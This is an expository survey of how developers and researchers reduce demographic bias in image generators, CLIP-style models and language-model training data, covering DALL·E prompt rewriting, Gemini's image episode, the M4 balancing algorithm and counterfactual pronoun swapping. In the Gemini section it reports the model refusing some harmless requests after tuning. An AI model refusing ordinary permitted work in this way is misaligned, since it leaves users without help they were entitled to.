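In July 2022 OpenAI announced a second fix, applied to the system around the model. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender, the system would produce a more diverse set of people. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the rates behind that figure or explain how the technique worked.

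A user, Andy Baio, worked it out the same day, as Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells*. He typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The system was evidently adding these words to the end of some prompts, and here they became the text on the sign. Offert and Phan objected that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". The description is fair, since the model's own associations stayed the same, but the technique was a quick way to change what users saw without retraining.

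OpenAI changed both the data and the prompts for DALL·E 3. In the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company wrote that it had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and, according to the company, reduced the bias against generating images of women, though it gave no figure for the reduction.

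Looser filters let more unsafe pictures into the training data, but the strictest filters may add little protection. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, then tested it on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which they had designed to provoke unsafe output. When one classifier flagged 1.2% of the training images as unsafe, 20.6% of the output was unsafe. Removing those images cut this to 16.6%. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7% of the collection, cut it only to 13.6%. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data contained. The team worked mainly with machine-made images and did not measure demographic bias, so the result supports narrower filters only on safety grounds. Some developers still prefer strict filters. *MONET* (2026),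 an open image dataset, excludes a picture if any one of three detectors flags it.

OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests before they reached DALL·E 3. In an early trial, the people in the images had been mostly white, young and female, so the company instructed ChatGPT to specify more diverse people. The rewriting caused other mistakes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. Describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't give her race.

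OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts met its goals, on a scale that is useful only for comparing versions. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. When a second model rewrote the prompts again, the score rose as high as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly because it slowed the system.

### Gemini's historically false pictures

In February 2024 Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate images of people, and suspended the feature within three weeks. Gizmodo reported in *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) that users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini had apparently refused to draw white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised better testing and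 changes to how the company launches products.

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

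A diversity rule therefore has to specify when it applies. OpenAI's 2022 rule depended on whether the prompt specified race or gender. That test isn't enough, because "a Viking warrior" doesn't mention race but largely settles it, whereas "a firefighter" leaves it open. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's training or the prompts, so the episode is not clear evidence against rewriting prompts in particular.

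### What developers have published since

OpenAI later tested for both kinds of error. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3 with the image generator built into GPT-4o, a newer model. The first three rows of the table come from requests for a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". The last row comes from requests that imply who should appear, such as "the founding fathers".

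| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People who appeared male | 86% | 79% |
| People who appeared white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Images that matched the expected group | 92% | 97% |

The newer model did better on every measure, but over half of its prompts still produced the same gender 20 times in a row. This suggests association bias, which the overall share of men can hide. The DALL·E 3 figures also give little support for rewriting prompts. OpenAI ran that model through a chat model, so the rewriting was presumably switched on, yet 90% of the people still appeared white. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training.

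OpenAI's more recent documents contain no comparable test. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no section on training data and no results on how the model portrays different groups. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, has one general paragraph about data, which mentions filters for quality, personal information and explicit material. Its tables cover unsafe images by category, including sexual content, hate and violence, but not demographic bias.

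Google DeepMind follows a similar pattern. For training data, its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and its card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) refer readers to the cards for the underlying language models. One of those, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, describes filtering out pornographic and violent content. Both image cards advertise "historically accurate scenes", but neither reports a test of demographic bias. The companies may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether a current filter removes more images of women than of men, the problem OpenAI disclosed in 2022.

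Outside researchers can still test the finished models. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Over 96% of the people appeared white in both OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The Google model's images skewed towards women and the OpenAI model's towards men. Balestri used the versions offered to software developers, so the companies' consumer apps might give different results.

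*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, with the American workforce. Across 20 occupations, the share of women in the pictures was on average 27 percentage points lower than in the workforce for version 1.5, 31 points lower for the later SDXL and 20 points lower for version 3 Medium. Women are 48% of scientists in the workforce data, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists the models drew.

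## Balancing gender in the data of an image-and-text model

OpenAI used weights to undo the effect of its own filter but did not correct the imbalance in the web data itself. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind went further and balanced a dataset towards a chosen target. They trained over 150 models with and without balancing, most of them on one billion pairs of images and captions from the web. They studied perceived gender, meaning the gender a program infers from an image or its caption, and its links to occupations.

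### How CLIP matches images to captions

All but a few of these models were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same for a text. During training, the model processes large batches of images with their captions and learns to make each image's vector similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions. Afterwards, a user can supply an image and any set of captions, and the model computes how similar the image is to each caption and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. A user can therefore test whether "man" or "woman" better fits a picture of a car, and CLIP tends to link cars, ties and tools with men. These associations can spread because developers build CLIP into other systems, including image generators.

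### Measuring the two kinds of bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give a formula for each of the two kinds of data bias. Let *s<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if an example shows group *k* and 0 if it doesn't, let *E* stand for the average over the dataset, and let *π<sub>k</sub>* be the share that the developer wants the group to have. Then

Representation bias = max<sub>*k*</sub> |*π<sub>k</sub>* − *E*[*s<sub>k</sub>*]|

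Representation bias is the largest distance between any group's actual share and its target share. The lopsided set of captions from the start of this reference has 80 men and 20 women, and the target is 50% each, so its representation bias is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3. The sorted set has 50 of each, so its representation bias is 0.

For association bias, let *y<sub>r</sub>* be 1 if the example carries label *r*, such as "pilot":

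Association bias = max<sub>*k*,*r*</sub> |*E*[*y<sub>r</sub>* | *s<sub>k</sub>* = 1] − *E*[*y<sub>r</sub>* | *s<sub>k</sub>* = 0]|

Association bias is the largest difference between how common a label is inside a group and outside it. In the sorted set, 45 of 50 men and 5 of 50 women are pilots, so the association bias is |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. In the lopsided set, half of each gender are pilots, so it is 0.

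The same formulas measure model bias if the model's probabilities replace the counts. A picture of a teapot contains no evidence about gender, so on average the model should give "man" and "woman" equal probability.

### How M4 picks the images

The team's algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives every example a weight *q* and looks for weights that satisfy two sets of conditions:

|*E*[*q* (*s<sub>k</sub>* − *π<sub>k</sub>*)]| ≤ *ε<sub>R</sub>*

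|*E*[*q* (*s<sub>k</sub>* − *π<sub>k</sub>*) *y<sub>r</sub>*]| ≤ *ε<sub>D</sub>*

The first line keeps each group's weighted share close to its target. The second does the same within each label, so that women make up the same share of pilots as of everyone else. The two *ε* values are small tolerances.

In the earlier sorted set, with women as the group, a target of 0.5 and "pilot" as the label, each of the 5 female pilots adds 0.5 to the second sum, each of the 45 male pilots subtracts 0.5, and nurses add nothing. Dividing by 100 captions gives −0.2, far from zero. If male pilots and female nurses each get a weight of 1/9, the set has in effect five people of each gender in each job. Both conditions then hold exactly, but the 100 captions count as only 20. Web data are less extreme, and most web images have no detectable gender, so the researchers could meet their conditions while keeping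 90% of the examples.

Deciding outright which images to keep or drop would take far too much computation for a large dataset. M4 instead treats the weight as a probability of keeping the image, and handles images one at a time as they arrive:

*q* = *η* − (*v* · *a* + *μ*) / *u*

Here *η* is the overall share to keep, 0.9 in this example. The vector *a* records how far the image pushes each condition off target, and *v* holds a running penalty for each condition. The number *μ* keeps the average weight at *η*, and *u* is an optional score for how useful the image is. The program sets results below 0 to 0 and caps high ones. If male pilots have been too common so far, the penalty on them is high, and the next image of one might get a weight of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, a 60% chance of staying. The program then adjusts the penalties slightly and moves to the next image. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues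 prove that the procedure converges on the best available weights. Their bound on the number of examples this takes depends on the number of groups and labels, not on the size of the dataset, so the method is practical for billions of images.

### Proxies

Balancing gender against occupation may not be enough. Even when half of the pilots in its training data are women, a model can still connect pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. "Machine" is then a proxy that links pilots to men. The team asked a language model for likely proxies, and it listed 42, including "briefcase", "tools", "helmet" and "sewing". They made one version of the data in which gender was unrelated to occupations, and another in which it was also unrelated to the proxies.

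The researchers point out that the theoretical case for proxies holds only if the list of proxies is complete. Removing some indirect links and leaving others can sometimes make the remaining bias worse.

### What balancing changed

To test representation bias, the team ran the models on about 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection mostly of objects and animals, and compared the average probabilities they assigned to "man" and "woman". Training on more examples did little to reduce the skew towards men. Balancing the data reduced it, and adding proxies reduced it further, particularly in models with longer vectors trained on more data.

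To measure association bias, they tested how differently the models matched men and women to each occupation in three collections of photographs of people. Longer training on the original data made this bias worse, probably because the model had more time to learn the pattern. Balancing reduced it again, but here adding the proxies made the result worse. The proxies add dozens of conditions, and the algorithm can't meet them all, so it presumably meets the ones on occupations less well.

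The team also tested the order of training by switching some models from original to balanced data, or the reverse, after 10% or 90% of the training. Representation bias followed whichever data came last, even if that was only the final tenth. Association bias changed gradually and depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A developer with a finished model can therefore correct its general preference for men with a short round of fine-tuning, but needs balanced data from the start to do much about the genders the model associates with words like "pilot" and "nurse".

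After the data was balanced, the models distinguished men from women about as well as before. This ability is needed to match an image to a caption about someone's mother, for example.

Balancing the data made the models better at classifying objects but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The researchers traced both changes to the loss of images of people, since balancing had removed about a quarter of the images in which a detector found an "adult". ImageNet, a classification test, has few people in it, so a model that trains on fewer people and more objects does better there. The same model does worse on COCO, a retrieval test in which about 40% of the images have captions that mention people. Dropping images of people at random reproduced both changes. Replacing words such as "she" with "the person" in captions, instead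 of dropping the images, seemed to avoid most of the damage, though the team left this for later work.

The loss in performance from balancing also disappeared with a better model and cleaner data. The team trained SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, on ten billion examples after removing pairs whose captions matched the image poorly. With balancing, the correct caption was among the model's top five for 87.1% of COCO images, up from 86.0%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. To test for association bias, the team gave the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, for example, the nurse. The table gives the percentage-point gap between how often the model chose the man and the woman, for the occupation where that gap was largest.

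| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 means about 65%. The improvement is real but small, which is the clearest reason the researchers conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient, and that developers should combine it with changes to the training method or the output.

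A side experiment supports them. On a standard set of American census records, an ordinary classifier predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 18.6 points. M4 cut this gap to 9.1 points. A fairness constraint during training cut it to 1.0, and two methods of adjusting the output cut it to 0.9 and 0.8, but all three made more errors than M4. On a second dataset, about credit card defaults, the gap started at only 2.1 points, and M4 did about as well as the alternatives.

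### Whether larger datasets make racial bias worse

Some researchers suspect that larger datasets do harm. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 public CLIP models trained on two versions of LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. One version has about 400 million image-caption pairs and the other two billion. The test images were 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, who had chosen their own race and gender from a short list. For each portrait, the model had to choose among eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. All but the first came from OpenAI's bias test for CLIP.

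In the larger type of model, moving from the small dataset to the big one raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller types, it fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, said when announcing the research that larger datasets make the "criminal" label more likely for people of colour, but the study found this only in the larger type of model.

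Even that half is weak evidence about scale. Four of the 14 models were trained on the bigger dataset, and only one of those was large, so the increase comes from a single model. LAION's curators also lowered the minimum score for a match between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28 for the bigger dataset, so the two datasets differed in filtering as well as size. The test also forces a choice among seven insults and one neutral description. Birhane and colleagues say that different labels, a different sentence or a different model could reverse the findings.

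Their more robust result, which has little to do with size, is that every model they tested gave "criminal" a higher probability for Black and Latino faces than for white and Asian ones. In one of the smaller models, trained on the smaller dataset, the probabilities were 66% for Black faces, 52% for Latino, 37% for white and 24% for Asian.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) identifies a plausible source. The researchers used classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the smaller LAION dataset. Among images whose captions contain crime-related words, people perceived as Black were 51% more common than in the dataset as a whole, and people perceived as Middle Eastern were three times as common. The researchers couldn't establish how far such patterns carry over into models, because too few of the images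 with the captions they needed showed people who weren't white.

### Later evidence on scale and balancing

For gender, Girrbach and colleagues measured the transfer from training data to model. They took over 2,000 social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and compared the share of women in the training images for each role with the model's gender leaning. A straight line through these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model, depending on the test images, and about 64% in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, not an experiment, but it agrees well with the effect of balancing in *CLIP the Bias*. About a third of the variation remains unexplained, and part of it may come from indirect links of the kind that proxies were meant to catch.

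Google DeepMind's *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of scale by training models on one, ten and a hundred billion different pairs, with the same amount of computation each time. The models labelled 83% to 88% of random ImageNet pictures "male" rather than "female", with no consistent change as the data grew. The links between gender and occupations didn't weaken either, so the 2024 finding held even with a hundred times as much data.

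Larger datasets do help with cultural coverage. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one model correctly identified where in the world a household photograph was taken 35.9% of the time after training on ten billion image-text pairs and 41.7% after a hundred billion, while scores on the usual Western-centred tests barely moved. Rare things appear often enough to learn only in a huge collection. Wang and colleagues also report smaller gaps in accuracy between rich and poor households and between regions, but these figures are less convincing because the changes are about one percentage point and the income gap grew in one of the three model sizes.

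Filtering the data to keep only the pairs that CLIP scored as good matches improved the Western-centred results but worsened the cultural ones. Seven languages, among them Bengali, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data. Reweighting the data to raise each to 1% clearly improved results in those languages and slightly worsened them in the others. However, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and found that adding languages improved retrieval but also increased gender and racial stereotypes.

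*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models and found a more favourable result for large datasets. It measured accuracy in the group where each model does worst, for example when recognising blond hair on men, who are rarely blond in the test collection. Models trained on more data tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. On a harder test, in which misleading backgrounds and objects surround pictures of cars, the correlation was 0.41, while model size had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). Data selection also mattered, as models trained on one carefully selected dataset averaged 78.7% on the car test, against 54.1% for an unselected one of similar size, though the two averages cover different models.

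Wang and colleagues measured something different, so this doesn't contradict their findings. A model can get better at recognising a blond man and still guess "male" when given a picture of a teapot.

Google has also used balancing in a released product. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a new family of models whose training data was filtered with the method from *CLIP the Bias*. In one mid-sized model, representation bias fell from 35.5% in the old version to 7.3% in the new one. If these figures measure the distance from an even split, the old model preferred one gender about 85% of the time and the new one about 57%. The team also changed the training method and the mix of languages, so the drop can't all be credited to balancing. Still, it is far larger than any drop achieved by adding data, and it is in the kind of bias that was easier to correct in the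 2024 experiments.

### Who chooses the target

M4 accepts any target share for each group, and the researchers deliberately leave the choice open. In a demonstration, they set the targets at 12% of images for men, 12% for women, and 1% for every age group, which were the medians of the shares already in the data. Using the medians keeps drastic changes to a minimum, but it does not show that the targets are fair. An equal share for every age group, for instance, differs from the make-up of any actual population.

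The second condition leaves developers less freedom than the first because it pushes the association between gender and each listed occupation towards zero. A developer who wanted the share of female pilots to match the workforce would have to change the algorithm. The developer's main decision is which labels to list. Few people would object to separating gender from "pilot", but separating it from "pregnant" would teach the model something false. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say that they don't discuss which associations are acceptable. In their experiments, they chose the occupations and used a language model to choose the proxies.

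Developers set other targets, such as the share of English, with less discussion. Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of their training pairs from English-language pages to score well on both English and multilingual tests. Wang and colleagues' raw collection was about 35% English. Choosing either share means deciding whose pictures and words the model learns from, and the people in the pictures have no say in that decision.

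### Guessing gender from appearance

Balancing gender requires a gender label for each image, and it isn't possible to ask the people in a billion web photographs their gender. M4 instead gets labels from an image classifier and from a search for gendered words in the caption. The two labels can disagree. In one example from the paper, the caption describes a male doctor asleep on a couch, but the classifier labels the person as a woman. M4 keeps both labels and removes the links between every combination of them, because merging the labels can hide a bias present in each.

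Errors are more serious when they affect some groups more than others. *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing image datasets, found that some of its models misread 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. Suppose a classifier labels pictures of 1,000 Black men and 1,000 Black women, and misreads 20% of the men as women but none of the women as men. It counts 800 men and 1,200 women. If a balancing program then drops a third of the supposed women, about 933 men and 667 women remain, which makes the dataset 58% male.

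Better classifiers reduce this problem. In a check of 648 images, Girrbach and colleagues found no case in which their classifier and the human annotators took a man for a woman or the reverse, although the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden. Ethnicity is harder to label. Two people labelling the same images agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.65), and the classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

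Improving accuracy would not show a developer how the people in the pictures describe themselves. Both teams sort people into men and women, so someone who is neither gets a wrong label or none, and balancing does not help them. Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future collections let people state their own gender and ethnicity. They release their own labels only on request, because a tool that sorts 200 million people by apparent ethnicity could also be used for surveillance.

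## Removing stereotypes from text and testing the models trained on it

Text is easier to balance than photographs, which depend on a classifier's guess about who is in them. A sentence about a woman usually contains a word such as "she" or "mother" that a program can find and change. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built around such words, partly to help developers meet European Union rules on biased data. The pipeline deletes strongly stereotyped sentences, then changes who other sentences are about until the groups are more equally represented. The treated text was more balanced, but models fine-tuned on it did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks.

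The researchers, most of them at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, tested the pipeline on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens of English news, Wikipedia articles and other web pages. They ran it separately for gender (two groups), age (three groups) and religion (five groups).

### Counting the groups

The pipeline needs a list of words for each group. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, suggested 300 words in each of 15 runs, and one of the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. "Manager" was cut from the male list because it is ambiguous, and "European" was cut from the Christian list because it is only associated with Christians. For gender, 142 pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt" remained. The list for middle-aged people had only 19 words left, compared with 83 for young people. One of the 19 is "middle", so the pipeline treats "the middle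 of the road" as a mention of middle-aged people.

A program then counts the listed words and calculates the Demographic Representation Score:

*DR* = ½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*c<sub>i</sub>* / *C* − 1 / *M*|

Here *M* is the number of groups, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of words that name group *i*, and *C* is the total for all groups. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share and an equal share. If 70% of the words are male and 30% are female, the score is ½ (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2. For two groups and an equal target, the score matches the representation bias formula in *CLIP the Bias*.

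The score is highest when every word names the same group. With *M* groups, that group is then 1 − 1/*M* above its equal share and each of the others is 1/*M* below, so the maximum is 1 − 1/*M*. Görge and colleagues give the maximum as 1/*M*, which is right only for two groups. Their own scores for age (0.355) and religion (0.409) exceed the limits this formula implies, 0.33 and 0.2. The correct limits are 0.67 and 0.8, so both scores are about half their maximum. Gender scores 0.216 out of a possible 0.5, or about 43% of its maximum, so it is nearly as unbalanced as religion, although religion's raw score is almost twice as high.

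Small Heap contains 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words, so 72% of its gendered words are male. The score treats equal shares as ideal, which for religion would mean as many mentions of Buddhists as of Christians. A developer can replace the equal shares with each group's share of the population, but the researchers did not try this.

### Deleting stereotypes

Only sentences with a listed word go on to the stereotype filter. A small language model answers six questions about each one, such as whether it expresses a belief about a group rather than a fact. A larger model then describes the wording of the suspicious sentences, such as whether they concern a whole group or one person, and a lasting trait or a single act. A formula based on people's ratings of other sentences converts these descriptions into a score from 0 to 1, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above about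 0.63.

A sentence claiming that men are interested only in sex and not in raising children scored 0.86. But "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which only describes someone, scored 0.72. The filter can therefore delete ordinary text about minorities, as C4's blocklist did. It also misses stereotypes that use an unlisted slang word or span two sentences.

The filter correctly classified 79.9% of 134 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand. This is only slightly better than the score of about 77% that a program would get by flagging nothing, since fewer than a quarter of the sentences contained a stereotype. On a measure that gives stereotypes and other sentences equal weight, the filter scored 72% and Perspective, the toxicity classifier, scored 64%. Across the whole collection, the filter deleted 15,645 sentences, or 2.8% of those that mention a group.

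### Swapping the people in a sentence

The last step is counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the group mentioned in a sentence and either adds the new version to the data or substitutes it for the original. In the usual method, as described in *Bias Beyond English* (2025), a developer copies each sentence containing a listed word, swaps the word in the copy, and fine-tunes a model on the enlarged dataset. Görge and colleagues instead replace the original sentence, and swap only from the larger group to a smaller one.

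The researchers compared two versions of the method. The basic version makes each swap with a 50% probability and picks the new word at random from those that fit the grammar. The careful version first skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "president" or "war", because changing it might falsify history. It then calculates how many swaps are needed for balance, usually uses a language model to choose the new word, and uses a language model to check that the result is grammatical and true.

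In one news sentence in Small Heap, a billionaire tech investor says he has enough backing for a ballot plan to split California into six states. The word "he" adds one to the male count and sends the sentence to the stereotype filter, which keeps it. Because the sentence contains no year and "ballot" isn't on the list of political words, the careful method changes "he" to "she". The final check accepts the new version, which reads naturally but is false because the investor was a man.

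The table shows the score before and after swapping. The last two columns give the share of decisions that a human judge considered correct in a sample of 100 sentences, including decisions to leave a sentence alone.

| Attribute | Original score | Basic swaps | Careful swaps | Correct, basic | Correct, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
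| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

For gender, the careful method was better on both counts. For age and religion, it made fewer mistakes than the basic method, mainly because it changed very little (about 1,300 sentences for age and 1,200 for religion). More than half of its decisions on religion were still wrong. Writers often use "he" or "she" in passing, but they seldom mention a person's religion unless it matters to the story. In one report, a Catholic school had dismissed a teacher after an obituary named her female partner. The basic method changed the school to a "muni school" (a muni is a Hindu sage) and the careful method changed it to a Hindu school, so both versions describe an event that never happened.

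The basic method almost certainly left Small Heap with more female words than male, reversing the original imbalance. Its gender score of 0.121 means that about 62% of the gendered words are of one gender, but the score has no plus or minus sign to show which. Balancing the text would take about 178,000 swapped words, and the method changed words in about 190,000 sentences, often more than one per sentence.

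*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes another method for making the swapped text more natural. A large model adds context to the swapped sentences, and a filter discards those that the smaller model to be trained rates as doubtful. The paper reports less gender bias after fine-tuning and no loss of language ability.

### What happened to the models

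Görge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on the gender data. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of untreated text from Small Heap.

The table shows the results for the largest model. HellaSwag tests common sense, so a higher score is better. The ideal score is 50% on CrowS-Pairs and 0 on BBQ. The last two columns show the share of women among the gendered answers, calculated from the published scores on the researchers' own test. In that test, a model completes phrases such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a" 100 times each.

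| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | HellaSwag | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Women in "female" jobs | Women in "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 60.0% | 64.1% | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| Untreated text | 53.6% | 60.3% | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| Basic swaps | 54.0% | 63.1% | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| Careful swaps | 54.6% | 62.5% | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

Fine-tuning on untreated text reduced bias more than the treatment did on both benchmarks. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that the treatment had reduced bias. The same happened on RedditBias, which compares how well a model predicts sentences about a disadvantaged group and matching sentences about the majority. The original model scored −4.75, where 0 means no difference. Fine-tuning on text with careful swaps brought the score to −1.55, and fine-tuning on untreated text brought it to −1.16.

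Across 12 pairings of three models with four standard benchmarks, the models trained on carefully swapped text did better than the original models in nine, but better than the models trained on untreated text in only four. Görge and colleagues point out that many earlier studies included only the comparison with the original model, so improvements attributed to debiasing may have come from fine-tuning itself. They recommend always testing the original model, a model fine-tuned on the original data and one fine-tuned on the treated data.

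One possible reason that untreated text reduces bias is that fine-tuning pulls a model towards whatever it is trained on. Much of Small Heap is edited news and encyclopedia articles, which are probably milder than the web as a whole. Fine-tuning also damaged the Llama models, as the HellaSwag scores show, and that may lower their bias scores too. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between language ability and measured bias across 16 standard language models.

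Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs, so the gap between careful swaps and untreated text in the table is only seven pairs. The team also appears to have trained each version only once.

The effect on job completions is much larger. Women made up 20% of the largest model's answers for jobs such as engineer when it was trained on untreated text, and 47% when it was trained on text with careful swaps. But their share also rose from 60% to 74% for jobs such as nurse, where it was already too high. The swaps only changed references to men into references to women, so they added female engineers to the training text but no male nurses.

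The gap between the two kinds of job still narrowed, from 40 percentage points to 27. It also narrowed in both smaller models, although in Qwen3 women already made up 85% of the answers for "female" jobs, so their share had little room to rise. The treated data therefore weakened the link between gender and occupation, at least in this short test, but it also made the models favour women overall. The obvious next experiment is to swap in both directions.

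### Changing the data during pretraining

An older experiment changed the data during pretraining. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open models with a public record of the data each was trained on and in what order, so researchers can restart training at any point and change a single thing. The team reran the last 7% of pretraining, or 21 billion tokens, for four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one model they also tried changing the last 21%. They could compare each altered model with one trained on the same text in the same order with the original pronouns.

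The altered models gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model connects with an occupation. The largest one went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Gender bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. This is good evidence that changing the data can change a model's bias even near the end of pretraining. However, this method isn't a way to make a fair model, because the training text in that final stretch had no masculine pronouns.

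Trhlik and colleagues intervened at an earlier stage by retraining small models from scratch. Their main model resembles BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words instead of writing text. They trained it on about 100 million words from children's books, speech, Wikipedia and similar sources. One training run takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT, so the team could run proper controls.

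For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the collection 59% larger. The model trained on it showed clearly less bias on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, a similar test. A control model, trained on the original collection plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences, improved only slightly. Both models lost about the same amount of language ability, so the loss came from the duplication rather than the swaps. Repeating the main experiment with four random starting points gave similar results.

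Using a model to rewrite references to both race and gender reduced bias further and slightly improved language ability. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, and did so more than deleting an equal number of harmless ones. But having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences in polite language reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced new biases.

These controlled results are more encouraging than those of Görge and colleagues, but they come from tiny models and only two bias benchmarks. Trhlik and colleagues regard their models as a low-compute way to find promising methods, which then need to be confirmed on larger models.

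### Why cleaner data may not make a fairer model

Fine-tuning may have produced weak results because pretraining outweighs it. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens, while the Llama 3 models were pretrained on about 15 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as many. Even ten passes over the fine-tuning data amount to less than a hundredth of the text that the *Pythia* team altered.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 versions of models saved at different stages of training. In one Olmo 2 model, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language, and changed little in later training. When shown pairs of sentences, the model also tended to prefer the stereotyped one more strongly when that sentence's wording was more common in the training text.

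The team then scrambled the word that names a group, which disrupted the models' preference for the stereotype, and tried to restore that preference by copying in internal activity recorded earlier. In a fine-tuned model, activity from its pretrained version worked about as well as the model's own, so fine-tuning had evidently left the mechanism behind the stereotype largely intact.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found something similar by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Most of the 32 biases were reasoning errors, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", so the result is weaker evidence about stereotypes.

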